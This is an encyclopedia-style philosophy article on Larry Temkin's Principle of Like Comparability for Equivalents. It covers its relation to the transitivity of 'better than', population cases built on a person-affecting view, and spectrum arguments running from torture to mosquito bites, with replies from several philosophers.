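# Temkin's Principle of Like Comparability for Equivalents and the transitivity of "better than"

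## What the principle says and how it relates to transitivity

The Principle of Like Comparability for Equivalents is the claim in value theory that two equally good outcomes must compare in the same way with any third outcome: if one of them is better than the third, so is the other, and likewise for worse and for equal. An outcome is any possible state of affairs that someone might rank as better or worse, such as a single life or a whole population. The comparisons are "all things considered", so they take account of everything relevant and not just one respect. The philosopher Larry Temkin named the principle in his 2012 book *Rethinking the Good*. Few people would question it. Temkin was interested in the picture of value that supports it, because the same picture supports a far more famous principle, the transitivity of "better than": if B is better than C, then any outcome A that is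 better than B must be better than C too.

In *Rethinking the Good*, an article introducing the book of the same name, Temkin (2014) states the principle that when A and B are equally good, "however A compares to some third alternative C" is also "exactly how B will compare to C".

Temkin's example of buying a car, which he uses to illustrate transitivity, also illustrates the like-comparability principle. A buyer compares seven models two at a time, dropping the worse car after each test drive and comparing the better one with the next model. Six comparisons are enough to find the best car, provided that no later car could be better than a winner yet worse than the car that winner beat. Now suppose that two of the cars, a hatchback and a saloon, are exactly equal, and the buyer drops the saloon on a coin toss. The buyer then finds that an estate car is better than the hatchback and buys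 the estate. The like-comparability principle guarantees that the estate is also better than the saloon, but if the principle is false, the saloon may be better than the estate.

The idea grew out of population ethics. In 1984 Derek Parfit published the Mere Addition Paradox, a puzzle about three populations in which plausible judgments about each pair cannot be combined into one ranking. Temkin (1987), in *Intransitivity and the mere addition paradox*, argued that on Parfit's own assumptions the puzzle threatened the notion of "better than" itself. That article prompted Stuart Rachels to devise, in 1993, the first spectrum argument against transitivity, a series in which each item seems slightly better than the one before but the last seems worse than the first. The published counterexamples of Rachels (1998) depend on the idea that pleasures and pains of enormously different intensity differ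 in kind. Temkin had a general diagnosis in print or in circulation by 2005, since Dancy (2005), in *Essentially Comparative Concepts*, discusses a Temkin paper that defines an "essentially comparative" principle as one whose relevant factors may vary with the alternatives. The 2012 book combined these ideas, and at least half of it is about spectrum arguments, according to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews piece *Rethinking the Good*. Temkin had argued for years that transitivity fails, but by then held only that several attractive premises, including transitivity, cannot all be true.

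### The logic of ties

Logicians usually build the comparative notions out of a single relation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* entry explains. Write A ≽ B for "A is at least as good as B". Then:

- A is better than B (A ≻ B) when A ≽ B but not B ≽ A.
- A and B are equally good (A ∼ B) when A ≽ B and B ≽ A.

If neither A ≽ B nor B ≽ A, the two are incommensurable: neither is better, and they are not equal. The principle now reads:

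*If A ∼ B, then for every C, A ≽ C exactly when B ≽ C, and C ≽ A exactly when C ≽ B.*

Those two conditions cover all four possibilities (better, worse, equal, incommensurable). Temkin's wording, "exactly how B will compare", is slightly stronger. Some philosophers divide incommensurable pairs into those that are "on a par" and those that cannot be compared at all, and his wording would require A and B to match in this respect too.

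The principle follows if "at least as good as" is transitive, that is, if A ≽ B and B ≽ C always give A ≽ C. The derivation is short:

1. Suppose A ∼ B. By definition A ≽ B and B ≽ A.
2. If A ≽ C, then B ≽ A and A ≽ C, so B ≽ C. Exchanging A and B gives the converse.
3. If C ≽ A, then C ≽ A and A ≽ B, so C ≽ B. Exchanging A and B again gives the converse.

Nothing here assumes that every pair of outcomes has a ranking, so the result holds even for someone who believes in widespread incommensurability.

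The principle does not in turn guarantee that "better than" is transitive. *Sources of transitivity* (Muñoz 2022) gives an example adapted from Condorcet's paradox of voting. Alan, Betty and Chico must all eat the same snack, and the numbers show how good each snack would be for each of them.

| | Alan | Betty | Chico |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apples | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Bananas | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Cherries | 0 | 1 | 2 |

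Suppose that one outcome is better than another whenever it is better for at least two of the three people. Then apples are better than bananas (Alan and Chico gain), bananas are better than cherries (Alan and Betty gain), and cherries are better than apples (Betty and Chico gain). This is a betterness cycle, in which each outcome is better than the next and the last is better than the first. The like-comparability principle holds trivially, because no snack ties with anything except itself. Majority rule is a poor theory of value, as Muñoz grants. It ignores how much anyone gains, and would rank cherries above apples even if Alan's stake in apples were a million times larger. But the example shows that the principle can hold when transitivity fails.

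"At least as good as" (≽) is transitive exactly when "better than" is transitive and the like-comparability principle holds. A ≽ B means that A is either better than B or equal to it, so a chain A ≽ B ≽ C can take four forms. If A is better than B and B is better than C, only the transitivity of "better than" establishes that A ≽ C. In the other three forms, at least one link is a tie, and the like-comparability principle is enough.

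The transitivity of "better than" does not guarantee the principle either. The *Preferences* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells an old example with a thousand cups of coffee, each holding one more grain of sugar than the last. Suppose a drinker dislikes sugar but notices only differences of fifty grains or more. For this drinker, the cup with no sugar is as good as the 40-grain cup, and the 40-grain cup is as good as the 80-grain cup, but the cup with no sugar is better than the 80-grain cup. "Better than" is transitive over these cups, yet the first two cups are equally good and compare differently with the third. The example shows that the principle and transitivity are logically separate, but it is weak evidence about value, because a drinker who cannot taste a difference may be wrong to call two cups equal.

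### Two pictures of value

Temkin traces both halves to the Internal Aspects View, which holds that how good an outcome is depends only on its own features, whatever it is compared with. An assessor can consider an outcome by itself, see how it fares in equality, justice, freedom, well-being and so on, and weigh these together. The weighing may be complicated, and the ideals may interact, but on this view there is a fact about how good the outcome is before any comparison, and Temkin suggests that a number can represent it.

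Suppose A and B each have a score of 1013, C has 990 and D has 950. A is better than C because 1013 is more than 990, and B must also be better than C because it has the same score as A, as the like-comparability principle requires. Transitivity follows from the ordering of numbers, since A's score is higher than C's and C's is higher than D's, so A's must be higher than D's. The scores also yield a third principle that economists value, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which says that how A compares with C depends only on A and C. Adding or removing D as an option doesn't change either score.

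Temkin thinks a range of numbers, say 1003 to 1023, would do as well as a single number. This is right provided "equally good" means having the same range. If overlap were enough for equality, the problem with the coffee cups would recur: an outcome at 1003–1023 would tie with one at 1015–1035, which would tie with one at 1030–1050, although 1003–1023 lies wholly below 1030–1050.

Muñoz separates three claims that Temkin's picture combines: that the better outcome is the one with the higher value, that an outcome keeps the same value in every comparison, and that values are ordered like numbers. Transitivity follows only from all three together, so internal scores are not enough. In the snack example, the value of apples can be the triple (10, 0, 1), which depends only on that outcome and never changes, but majority rule over such triples still produces a cycle.

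Whether the like-comparability principle also needs the ruler depends on what counts as a tie. Suppose first that two outcomes are equal when neither wins a majority. Let A be worth (10, 1, 5) to Alan, Betty and Chico, B (0, 10, 5), and C (5, 0, 6). A and B tie, because Alan prefers A, Betty prefers B and Chico is indifferent. But A beats C by two to one, while B loses to C by two to one, so the principle fails even though all the values are internal and fixed.

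Suppose instead that equally good outcomes are those with exactly the same value. Then the principle doesn't need a scale for measuring value, since whatever determines how A's value compares with C's also determines how B's does. Temkin (2014) argues along these lines in *Reply to Persson*. Ingmar Persson had proposed that, on internal grounds alone, X might match Y in value and Y match Z while X and Z differed. Temkin answers that if X has value K and Z has a different value M, Y's own features may give it K or M, but not both. On this reading, the Internal Aspects View supports the like-comparability principle more firmly than it supports transitivity. But the reading requires a stricter notion of equality, on which A and B in the majority example tie without being equally good.

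On the rival picture, the Essentially Comparative View, the factors that matter in judging an outcome, and how much they matter, can depend on which alternative it is compared with. Temkin thinks that many familiar ideals work this way. One is the Pareto principle, which says that an outcome is better if it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else. People usually take this principle to apply only where both outcomes contain the same people, so it may apply when A is compared with B but not when A is compared with C. Another is a view about harm to particular people, which underlies the population cases.

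An artificial relation makes the mechanics visible. Handfield, in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, stipulates that x is "more ertnog" than y if x is taller by at least two inches or, when their heights differ by less than that, if x is heavier. Weight counts in some comparisons and drops out of others. Take three people:

| | Height (inches) | Weight (pounds) |
| --- | --- | --- |
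| A | 70 | 150 |
| B | 71 | 150 |
| C | 72 | 140 |

A and B are equally ertnog, since they are close in height and identical in weight. C is more ertnog than A because of their heights, and B is more ertnog than C because of their weights. C therefore ranks above one of two equals and below the other. If A gains a pound, the rankings form a full cycle, with A above B, B above C, and C above A. None of this violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, since each comparison depends only on the two people being compared. That principle fails only if the other available options affect a comparison, as they do if an outcome counts as harming someone because a better alternative for that person was available.

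Handfield argues that the Essentially Comparative View permits failures of transitivity but does not entail them. Suppose x is "more fleepish" than y whenever x is at least two inches taller, and all other pairs are unranked. Nobody has a degree of fleepishness of their own, yet the relation is transitive. Handfield also points out that Temkin's examples change the set of available options from one pair to the next. "Better than, given these options" may be transitive within every fixed set, and by the same reasoning equals may compare alike within every fixed set. For Temkin this is not enough, because people carry conclusions from one choice to another. Handfield thinks Temkin overrates the benefit of being able to do this, but the car buyer, who never has more than two cars in view, depends on it at every step.

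### The principle as a premise in other arguments

Philosophers who have no quarrel with transitivity use the like-comparability principle all the time, usually without naming it. The best-known case is the small-improvement argument for incommensurability. When neither of two things seems better, they might be exactly equal or they might be incommensurable, and the argument offers a way to tell. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, illustrates it with a career in law and a career in philosophy:

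1. The legal career (A) is neither better nor worse than the philosophical one (B).
2. The legal career with an extra $1,000 (A+) is better than the legal career without it.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A and B were not equally good.

The conclusion follows from the three premises only with the further claim that if A and B had been equal, anything better than A would have been better than B. This claim is an instance of the like-comparability principle. Joseph Raz states this step explicitly in his version, which uses a lawyer and a clarinettist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* entry traces related arguments about preference back to Leonard Savage in 1954 and Duncan Luce in 1958, so the premise was used for decades before it was named.

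Chang's more abstract version uses the principle twice. Suppose that adding a dollar can never change a career from being worse than a very different career to being better than it. If the two careers were exactly equal, adding fifty cents to one would make it better than the other, and taking fifty cents away would make it worse. Adding a dollar to the worse version would therefore make it better than the other career, which contradicts the supposition.

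Critics have mostly questioned whether the two careers really are neither better, worse nor equal. Some say that one career is better or that they are equal, but people cannot tell which. Chang replies with the example of a drinker who finds neither a cup of coffee nor a cup of tea tastier, and who does not find a slightly more fragrant tea tastier than the coffee either. The drinker is unlikely to be ignorant of how the drinks taste to them. Other critics say the careers only seem to be neither better, worse nor equal because "better than" is vague. Chang accepts that none of these three relations holds, but argues that the careers may still be comparable by a fourth relation, "on a par".

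A different way to resist the argument is to reject the like-comparability principle and say that the careers may be exactly equal, even though the raise makes one better than it was but not better than the other. Few would welcome that, since it leaves no obvious way to tell equality from incommensurability. Defenders of the principle can also use the argument to answer any alleged counterexample by saying that the two outcomes were never equal. A critic therefore needs grounds for calling them equal that do not come from how they compare with other things.

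The principle also matters within the dispute about transitivity. Suppose that A is better than B and B is better than C, but A and C are equally good. Transitivity fails, though there is no cycle, because A and C are tied. A small improvement to C seems to produce one. Let C+ be slightly better than C but still worse than B. Since C+ is better than C, and C is as good as A, the principle implies that C+ is better than A, which completes the cycle A ≻ B ≻ C+ ≻ A.

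In a note in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, Nebel (2018) points out that the step from C to A is an extra assumption. It follows from the transitivity of "at least as good as", but someone who rejects the transitivity of "better than" might well reject that too. They can still hold that "better than" is never cyclic. This makes a large difference to someone who has to choose, because in the cycle every option is worse than some other option. If the like-comparability principle is rejected, C+ need not be better than A, and it can remain true that no option on the list is better than A.

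## Equal populations that compare differently with a third

Temkin challenges the like-comparability principle with populations that differ only in who lives at which level of well-being. His argument uses the Narrow Person-Affecting View, a view about how to rank outcomes when the choice between them affects who will exist. Call people "independently existing" if they will exist whatever the chooser does, and "dependently existing" if their existence turns on the choice. The view then gives two instructions:

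1. Make independently existing people as well off as possible.
2. Ignore dependently existing people, except to avoid harming them.

An outcome harms a dependently existing person only if that person would be better off in another available outcome. The size of the harm is the gap between the person's level and the best level they could have had.

The view extends the philosopher Jan Narveson's 1973 remark that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. Temkin adds the instruction about harm. Nobody has to create a happy person, but if someone does, the new person's interests count as much as anyone else's.

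### Three ways to settle a planet

In outcome I of Temkin's example, ten billion people, the A people, live at level 1000. They can settle a second planet, which would add another ten billion people and change the A people's level. The new people would be either the C people or an entirely different group, the D people. All the lives are well worth living.

| Outcome | A people | C people | D people |
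| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | 1000 | – | – |
| IV | 1100 | 800 | – |
| V | 800 | 1100 | – |
| VI | 800 | – | 1100 |

IV and V contain the same people, but groups A and C have swapped levels of well-being. Moving from IV to V lowers each A person's level by 300 and raises each C person's by 300, and the groups are the same size, so the two outcomes are equally good. Theories that differ on much else give the same result. Both outcomes have the same total well-being and the same average, 950. The "wide" person-affecting view, on which it matters how well people fare but not who they are, also ranks them as equal. None of these grounds involves a third outcome.

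V and VI are also equal. The A people are at 800 in both, and neither outcome harms the newcomers, because the C people do not exist in VI and the D people do not exist in V.

But IV is better than VI, because the A people are at 1100 in IV and at 800 in VI. The C people are only at 800 in IV, but they could not have been better off when VI is the only alternative, so IV does not harm them. IV and V are therefore equally good but compare differently with VI, contrary to the like-comparability principle.

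Populations IV and V are equally good, but they also compare differently with population I. IV is better than I, since the A people gain 100 and the C people are not harmed. V is worse than I, since the A people lose 200 and the good lives of the C people do not count in its favour.

A defender of the principle might reply that IV and V were never exactly equal. Small changes to the numbers make this reply less useful. (The changes are an illustration, not Temkin's own.) Lower the A people to 1099 in IV, and raise them to 801 in VI:

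- V is better than IV, because the C people gain 300 each and the A people lose only 299.
- VI is better than V, because the A people are at 801 instead of 800.
- IV is better than VI, because the A people are at 1099 instead of 801.

This is a betterness cycle with no ties. The margins need not be tiny. If the A people are at 1000 in IV and 900 in VI, each outcome in the cycle is better than the next by 100 for each member of a group.

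### Doubts about the person-affecting view

All of this assumes the Narrow Person-Affecting View, which Temkin concedes is implausible in many other cases. In Parfit's Non-Identity Problem, for example, a policy that makes life worse for future generations may also change who is born, in which case it harms nobody by the definition above. Taken literally, the definition gives no objection to creating someone whose life is pure misery, if that person would otherwise never have existed. Temkin claims only that the view is plausible for a certain range of cases, including IV to VI. He expects many people to share his judgments about these cases, but offers no survey.

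Ross (2015), in *Rethinking the person-affecting principle*, argued that all of Temkin's formulations face serious problems. He proposed a replacement in the same spirit, and argued that someone who accepts a view of this kind need not reject transitivity. In *Rethinking Rethinking the Good*, a reply in the same journal issue, Temkin "significantly" reassessed the view but still stressed how much we must give up to keep transitivity. Thornley (2024), in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, objects to person-affecting views in general. He uses imaginary cases in which one person divides into two to argue that these views either face versions of the problems that impersonal views face, or turn out not to be very person-affecting.

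Temkin uses infinite populations to show that rejecting the view, and IV to VI with it, is harder than it looks. In each of the outcomes O3, O4 and O5, one person lives at level −1, another at −2, another at −3, and so on, each on a different planet and at a different time. A negative level means a life not worth living. The people in O3 exist in neither of the other outcomes, so O3 seems neither better nor worse than O4 or O5.

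However, everyone in O5 also lives in O4, ten places further down the list. The person at −1 in O5 is at −11 in O4, the person at −2 is at −12, and so on. The first ten places in O4 go to ten extra people, whose lives are so bad that they would rather never have been born. So O5 is better than O4, although each is as good as O3.

Everyone who would live in O5 is better off there than in O4. This is a much less controversial reason for preferring O5 than neutrality about creating happy people, which this case doesn't require. But the reason depends on the lists of people being endless. Suppose each list stops after 1,000 people. Then 990 people live in both outcomes and are ten units better off in O5, a total gain of 9,900. The last ten people in O5, at levels −991 to −1000, don't exist in O4. O4 instead has ten other people at levels −1 to −10, whose total is 9,900 higher, which offsets the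 gain. The Narrow Person-Affecting View still favours O5, because it ignores people who exist in only one of the outcomes, but O5 is no longer better for everyone in it, as it is when the lists are endless and there are no last ten people.

Another of Temkin's infinite examples is similar. In one world, each new person spends a day in Hell and then eternity in Heaven, but the population grows so fast that every day twice as many people are in Hell as in Heaven. In the other world, the population grows at the same rate, but each person spends a day in Heaven and then eternity in Hell. Temkin firmly prefers the world with only one day of Hell per person, even though it is worse on every day. If both worlds ended after four days, the first would have contained 27 people, 18 of whom had known only Hell, and the preference would be much harder to defend.

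In *Vaulting Intuition*, a critical notice of Temkin's book, Voorhoeve (2013) doubts that intuitions about infinite populations provide much evidence about how to distribute benefits. If he is right, the finite case still stands, but it relies on neutrality about creating happy people, which total utilitarians and others reject.

### Which outcomes are available

Temkin's verdicts on IV, V and VI come from three separate choices, each between two outcomes. Handfield's objection that Temkin changes the available options between comparisons has particular force here, because the view defines harm by what else was available. A simple score shows the effect. For each outcome, take the level of the A people and subtract the harm to each of the newcomers. (The scoring is an illustration, not Temkin's or Handfield's own.)

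| Available outcomes | IV | V | VI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IV and V | 800 | 800 | – |
| V and VI | – | 800 | 800 |
| IV and VI | 1100 | – | 800 |
| IV, V and VI | 800 | 800 | 800 |

When all three outcomes are available, IV harms the C people by 300, since they could have been at 1100 in V. This harm cancels the A people's advantage, and all three outcomes tie. Within any row, each outcome has a single number, so "better than" is transitive and equally good outcomes compare the same way with any third. The apparent counterexample comes from combining verdicts from different rows.

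The same scoring, applied to the strict cycle, gives 799 for IV, 800 for V and 801 for VI when all three are available, so VI is best and there is no cycle. But if V is unavailable, IV beats VI by 1099 to 801. Adding V therefore reverses the order of the other two, even though V is not the best option.

Handfield expects such reversals. He notes that on Temkin's approach, a very happy population might be better than a larger, less happy one when those are the only two options, yet worse when a third population is also available. He concludes that people should not combine judgments of betterness from different sets of options. He grants that this is a serious limitation, but considers it less damaging than losing transitivity within a set.

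The dependence on other options also makes the view look odd. If only I and IV are available, IV is better by 1100 to 1000. If V is also available, IV drops to 800 and I becomes the best outcome. The view then implies that the A people should stay as they are, even though IV would improve their lives and give ten billion others lives well worth living.

Voorhoeve keeps transitivity by describing outcomes more finely. In his example, curing billions of people of a very slight impairment is better than curing ten thousand of a considerable one, curing the ten thousand is better than saving one person from death, and saving the one person is better than curing the billions. These judgments appear to form a cycle. On the moral view he examines, however, claims to relief from a slight impairment become irrelevant when someone's life is at stake. Curing the billions when their claims are relevant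 is therefore a different outcome from curing them when their claims are irrelevant, so the judgments don't form a cycle.

The same treatment works for IV, although Voorhoeve does not discuss that case. IV scores 1100 without harm to the C people and 800 with it. Outcome I scores 1000, and V and VI score 800 each. These scores put all five outcomes in one order, which holds across every choice. Of the two versions of IV, V is equal only to the harmful one, and both are equal to VI.

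Temkin replies to this strategy, in a passage Voorhoeve quotes, that if an alternative's identity depends on which other options are available, then transitivity doesn't really apply, and people can no longer find the best option by comparing two at a time. Temkin thinks this would cause difficulties similar to those of giving up transitivity. Voorhoeve answers that transitivity does apply, because it makes sense to say that curing the billions is better when their claims are relevant than when they are not, even though nobody could face a choice between the two. He also argues that the main reason to want transitivity is to avoid cases in which every option is worse than some other, not convenience.

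Voorhoeve is right that his method avoids dead ends, and once the outcomes have their full descriptions, comparing them in pairs works again. But the full descriptions require a complete list of options before the first comparison. A planner using the numbers from the strict cycle might compare IV with VI, reject VI, and then discover that V is possible. The planner would then have to reconsider VI, because it is now the best of the three.

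Handfield also suggests that where value depends on comparison, it is better to accept incommensurability than to give up transitivity. Many philosophers already accept that some values are incommensurable. People with incomplete preferences can also avoid exploitation more easily than people with cyclic ones, by following a simple rule such as keeping what they have when neither option is better. If IV and V are incommensurable, the like-comparability principle does not apply to them. The suggestion is credible for the one-unit version of the cycle, because such a small gain might not settle a comparison between incommensurable outcomes. It is less credible when the C people would gain 300 each and the A people would lose only 200.

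### Fixed values with gaps in them

Muñoz accepts that a person-affecting principle can produce cycles but thinks that the values of the outcomes can stay fixed throughout. He gives an example with three worlds, each containing two of three people:

| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alan | 10 | 5 | – |
| Betty | – | 20 | 5 |
| Chico | 5 | – | 20 |

Suppose that, counting only people who exist in both worlds, one world is better than another if it is better for someone and worse for no one. World 1 is better than world 2 because it is better for Alan, world 2 is better than world 3 because it is better for Betty, and world 3 is better than world 1 because it is better for Chico. Each person's welfare in a given world stays the same in every comparison, but whose welfare counts depends on who exists in both of the worlds being compared.

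Temkin's case has the same structure. If the levels of the A, C and D people are listed in that order, IV is (1100, 800, –), V is (800, 1100, –) and VI is (800, –, 1100). Adding up the gains and losses of the groups that exist in both outcomes gives a difference of zero between IV and V and between V and VI, but IV is 300 better than VI. This extension of Muñoz's method is only an illustration, but it gives all of Temkin's verdicts without changing the value of any outcome.

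Gaps aren't essential, as the example of majority rule over three people's fixed values showed, and two dimensions are enough. Let P be worth (2, 0), Q (0, 2) and R (1, −1), and count a split as a tie. P ties with Q, and Q ties with R, but P beats R on both dimensions. As a claim about value, this is weaker than Temkin's case, because a split is a poor reason for calling P and Q equal, whereas IV and V tie because equal gains and losses balance out. R is P made worse in both respects but still ties with Q, so anyone persuaded by the small-improvement argument will say that P and Q are incommensurable.

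Muñoz prefers fixed values because Betty's happiness is part of what makes world 2 good, whether or not she exists in the alternative. A theory that excludes her happiness from world 2's value whenever the alternative lacks her does not account for this. He admits that some philosophers would see no real difference between two theories that rank everything the same way. But the theories may differ when there are more than two options. When IV, V and VI are all available, the strict cycle remains if the rule for gaps applies to each pair separately, but vanishes if harm depends on everything available, as in Temkin's own definition.

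Persson (2014), in *Internal or External Grounds for the Nontransitivity of "Better/Worse than"*, argues that X can match Y and Y match Z while X and Z differ, using an example with the same person and the same options throughout. In the example, someone whose nerves register only differences of at least two units receives painful stimuli of one, two and three units. The one-unit and two-unit stimuli hurt equally, and so do the two-unit and three-unit stimuli, but the three-unit stimulus hurts more than the one-unit stimulus. If the badness of a pain depends on how it feels, the one-unit and two-unit pains are equally bad but compare differently with the three-unit pain.

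The case resembles the cups of coffee with slightly different amounts of sugar, where a drinker may fail to notice a real difference. Persson argues that pains can't differ unnoticed in this way, because a pain has no unfelt aspects. Parfit disagreed, holding that a pain can become less bad by an amount too small to notice. Temkin thinks the apparent equality is either an illusion, like the drawing in which arrowheads make equal lines look unequal, or a sign that the value of the middle pain changes depending on which pain it is compared with. He expects that someone who considered all three pains together would find that they were not all equal. Persson grants that nobody who felt all three at once could find that two pairs match and the third doesn't, but he attributes this to divided attention, which makes the comparisons less accurate.

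Persson also considers a proposal he traces to the philosopher Nelson Goodman, that two things are exactly alike only if they match all the same things. On that definition the one-unit and two-unit pains are not exactly alike, since only the two-unit pain matches the three-unit pain. If equality in value works the same way, the like-comparability principle is true by definition. Persson replies that this begs the question, and that whether two pains feel the same should depend on those two pains alone. He also sees no need for a hidden difference between the one-unit and two-unit pains, because the gap of two units between the weakest and strongest stimuli is enough to explain why the pains they cause feel different.

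## From torture to mosquito bites by small steps

The population cases do little to persuade anyone who rejects person-affecting views. Temkin's best-known challenge to transitivity does not depend on such views, because it concerns the pains of a single person. It starts from two questions that he asks lecture audiences.

Temkin first asks people to choose, for themselves or someone they love, between a pain and a slightly milder pain that lasts two, three or five times as long. Almost everyone chooses the shorter, more intense pain. Temkin does not say how intense the pains are or how long they last, because the answer does not seem to depend on either.

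The second question compares two lives. One has fifteen mosquito bites a month and, at some point, two years of excruciating torture. A pill then removes all memory of the pain, and there is no lasting damage. The other has sixteen bites a month and no torture. Almost everyone chooses the life without torture, however long the lives are.

The two answers apply to a series of lives, each with fifteen mosquito bites a month. The first life also includes the two years of torture. In each later life, the additional pain is slightly milder than in the life before but lasts at least twice as long. In the last life, the pain is no worse than one extra bite a month, but it continues for most or all of a very long life. According to the first answer, each life is better than the next, but according to the second, the last life is better than the first.

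The evidence for these answers comes from shows of hands. At a 2012 lecture, an audience of about forty agreed unanimously on the first question, and all but one agreed on the second. Temkin estimates that well over 95% of the thousands of people he has asked give the usual answers. Voorhoeve objects that this is not proper evidence, and there seems to be no controlled study of the series.

In the nearest survey, *Partial Aggregation*, Kneer and Viehoff asked 77 people in the United States whether a hospital should treat ten patients with a serious condition or a larger number with a lesser one. Participants could say how large the second group would have to be, or that no number would be enough. When the choice was between fatal appendicitis and a cyst that causes mild pain once a month, 94% said that no number would be enough, which fits the usual answer to Temkin's second question. But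 68% also said this when the lesser condition was a brain growth that causes constant, often severe headaches. Temkin's steps are much smaller than the one from fatal appendicitis to this growth, and choosing between patients raises questions of fairness that comparing one person's pains does not. The survey therefore neither supports nor refutes the usual answer to his first question.

### The two Standard Views

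Temkin turns the answers into two general principles:

- **The First Standard View:** In general, a sharper pain for a shorter time is better than a milder pain for a longer time, if the difference in intensity is small enough and the difference in duration is large enough.
- **The Second Standard View:** In general, a sharp pain that lasts long enough to damage a life significantly is worse than a much milder pain that has little effect on the life, even if the mild pain lasts for virtually any length of time.

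Call the lives L1, L2 and so on up to Ln. The conflict with transitivity is then easy to derive:

1. By the First Standard View, L1 is better than L2, L2 is better than L3, and so on up to Ln.
2. By transitivity, L1 is better than L3, therefore better than L4, and eventually better than Ln.
3. By the Second Standard View, Ln is better than L1.
4. But no outcome can be both better and worse than another.

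The series must also reach the mild end in a finite number of steps. Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve argued in 2003 that the argument was invalid because, as in Zeno's paradox, a series of ever smaller steps may never reach its end. If torture has intensity 100 and each step halves the remaining distance to 50, the pain keeps getting milder but never falls below 50. Carlson tried to answer this objection in *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox* (2005). Temkin's 2012 version requires a finite series, which removes the problem.

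Oscar Horta suggested that the two Standard Views contradict each other. In *Reply to Horta*, Temkin (2014) answers that they apply to different comparisons. The First Standard View covers pains of similar intensity, where it seems right to multiply intensity by duration. The Second covers pains that differ greatly in intensity, where that multiplication seems irrelevant. The views conflict only if "better than" is transitive. Love, for example, is not transitive, so John can love Mary and Mary can love Tim although John does not love Tim. Temkin concludes that the factors relevant to judging the first life depend on whether it is compared with the second life or the last, as the Essentially Comparative View allows.

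### A version with ties

Temkin's series contains no ties, so the like-comparability principle does not apply to it directly. The following variation, which is not Temkin's, illustrates how it can apply. Suppose that at each step some duration would make the milder pain exactly as bad as the sharper one. Let T1 be the life with two years of torture. Let T2 be a life with a slightly milder pain that lasts exactly long enough to make T2 equal to T1, let T3 be equal to T2 in the same way, and so on up to Tn, where the pain is like a mosquito bite.

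T1 and T2 are equally good, so the principle requires them to compare in the same way with T3. T2 is equal to T3, so T1 must be too. By the same reasoning, T1 is equal to T4, and so on up to Tn. This contradicts the Second Standard View, on which Tn is better than T1.

If the Second Standard View is right and all the ties are real, the principle must fail at a definite place. Let Tk be the first life in the series that is not equal to T1. The life just before Tk is equal to both T1 and Tk. So that life and T1 are equally good, but T1 is not equal to Tk.

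The durations in this version need not be enormous. If badness is intensity multiplied by duration, and torture has intensity 100, then two years of torture are as bad as two years and about a week at intensity 99. If we continue down to intensity 1, we reach a mild pain that lasts 200 years.

The argument depends on the assumption that, at some duration, the milder pain is exactly as bad as the more intense one. This seems natural, because the milder pain is less bad when both last equally long and worse when it lasts five times as long. But there may instead be a range of durations in between for which neither pain is worse and yet they are not equally bad. The small-improvement argument would support such a range, but it assumes the like-comparability principle, so it cannot be used to defend that principle here.

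### Letting mild pain outweigh torture

Some total utilitarians and economists reject the Second Standard View. They say that enough extra mosquito bites would be worse than two years of torture, and therefore that L1 is better than Ln. They can then accept both transitivity and the like-comparability principle.

Temkin replies that, by the same reasoning, a long enough existence as something like an oyster would be better than a million years of flourishing human life. The reasoning also implies that enough people each getting one lick of a lollipop could outweigh an innocent person's years of agony and slow, lonely death. Temkin grants that utilitarians who accept all this are consistent, but thinks they overlook how pain is distributed and how it affects a life.

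Utilitarians answer that people cannot judge such cases. John Broome, in *Weighing Lives* (2004), and Derek Parfit both urged distrust of intuitions about very large numbers. Michael Huemer suggests that these intuitions fail because people judge how bad something is by how much aversion they feel when they think about it. People can feel only so much aversion, so a billion years of discomfort cannot feel a thousand times worse than a million years, even if it is.

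This explanation is less effective against a series with modest numbers. Handfield's *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness* describes one with twelve stages, from a month of excruciating torture through food poisoning, flu, migraine and a bee sting to a mosquito bite that lasts for years. His argument requires the torture to be worse than a bite of that duration, not worse than a bite of every duration. Temkin also has a series about depression, in which the number of people grows instead of the length of a life. In the first outcome, ten people are severely depressed six days a week. In the second, fifty are slightly less depressed five days a week, and the series continues down to a group who feel "pretty down" once a month. With eight levels and five times as many people at each step, the last group would have 781,250 members. People encounter numbers of that size in ordinary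 life, but with a total this small it is also less obvious that the ten severe cases are worse.

Huemer has another argument, which does not depend on distrusting anyone's intuitions. It works for any cycle with an even number of outcomes. Suppose that A, B, C and D are pains, and that A is better than B, B better than C, C better than D, and D better than A. Now compare suffering both A and C with suffering both B and D. The first pair seems better, because A is better than B and C is better than D. But the second pair also seems better, because B is better than C and D is better than A. Temkin accepts that two things cannot each be better than the other. He can avoid the contradiction only by denying that a combination of pains must get worse when each pain in it is replaced by a worse one. He might say that pains matter differently in combination, but that makes cycles harder to accept.

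### Neighbours that cannot be ranked

Handfield keeps a version of the Second Standard View and gives up the First. He argues that the First is the easiest premise to doubt, because it makes a claim about every step in the series, while torture versus mosquito bites is a single, very stark comparison. He suggests that some neighbours in the series are incommensurable with each other.

Handfield imagines a subject who can swap one item on the list for the next. The subject usually prefers the shorter, sharper pain, but hesitates between years of flu and a longer period of migraine. The subject keeps whichever of the two they already have, even if the experimenter adds a small bonus to the other. The same thing happens at one other point on the list.

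Handfield needs at least two such gaps. Suppose the only gap were between flu and migraine. Migraine would be better than the sprained ankle that follows it, and each later stage would be better than the next, down to the mosquito bite, which is better than torture. Torture would be better than the stage after it, and so on down to flu. By transitivity, migraine would be better than flu, so the two would not be incommensurable.

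Other philosophers describe the gaps differently. Parfit appealed to "imprecise comparability", the idea that the difference between two items may have no exact size. Chang says in *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion* that this idea is compatible with the view that one of any two comparable items is better or they are equal, whereas her own notion of being "on a par" is not. She applies parity to Parfit's series of ever larger and less happy populations, where a single step between populations that are on a par is enough to block the conclusion that the last is better than the first. Hájek and Rabinowicz say that some populations in that series are only "almost better" than their predecessors. Unlike "better", "almost better" allows cycles, which would explain why every step looks convincing. They think the same account works for other spectrum arguments.

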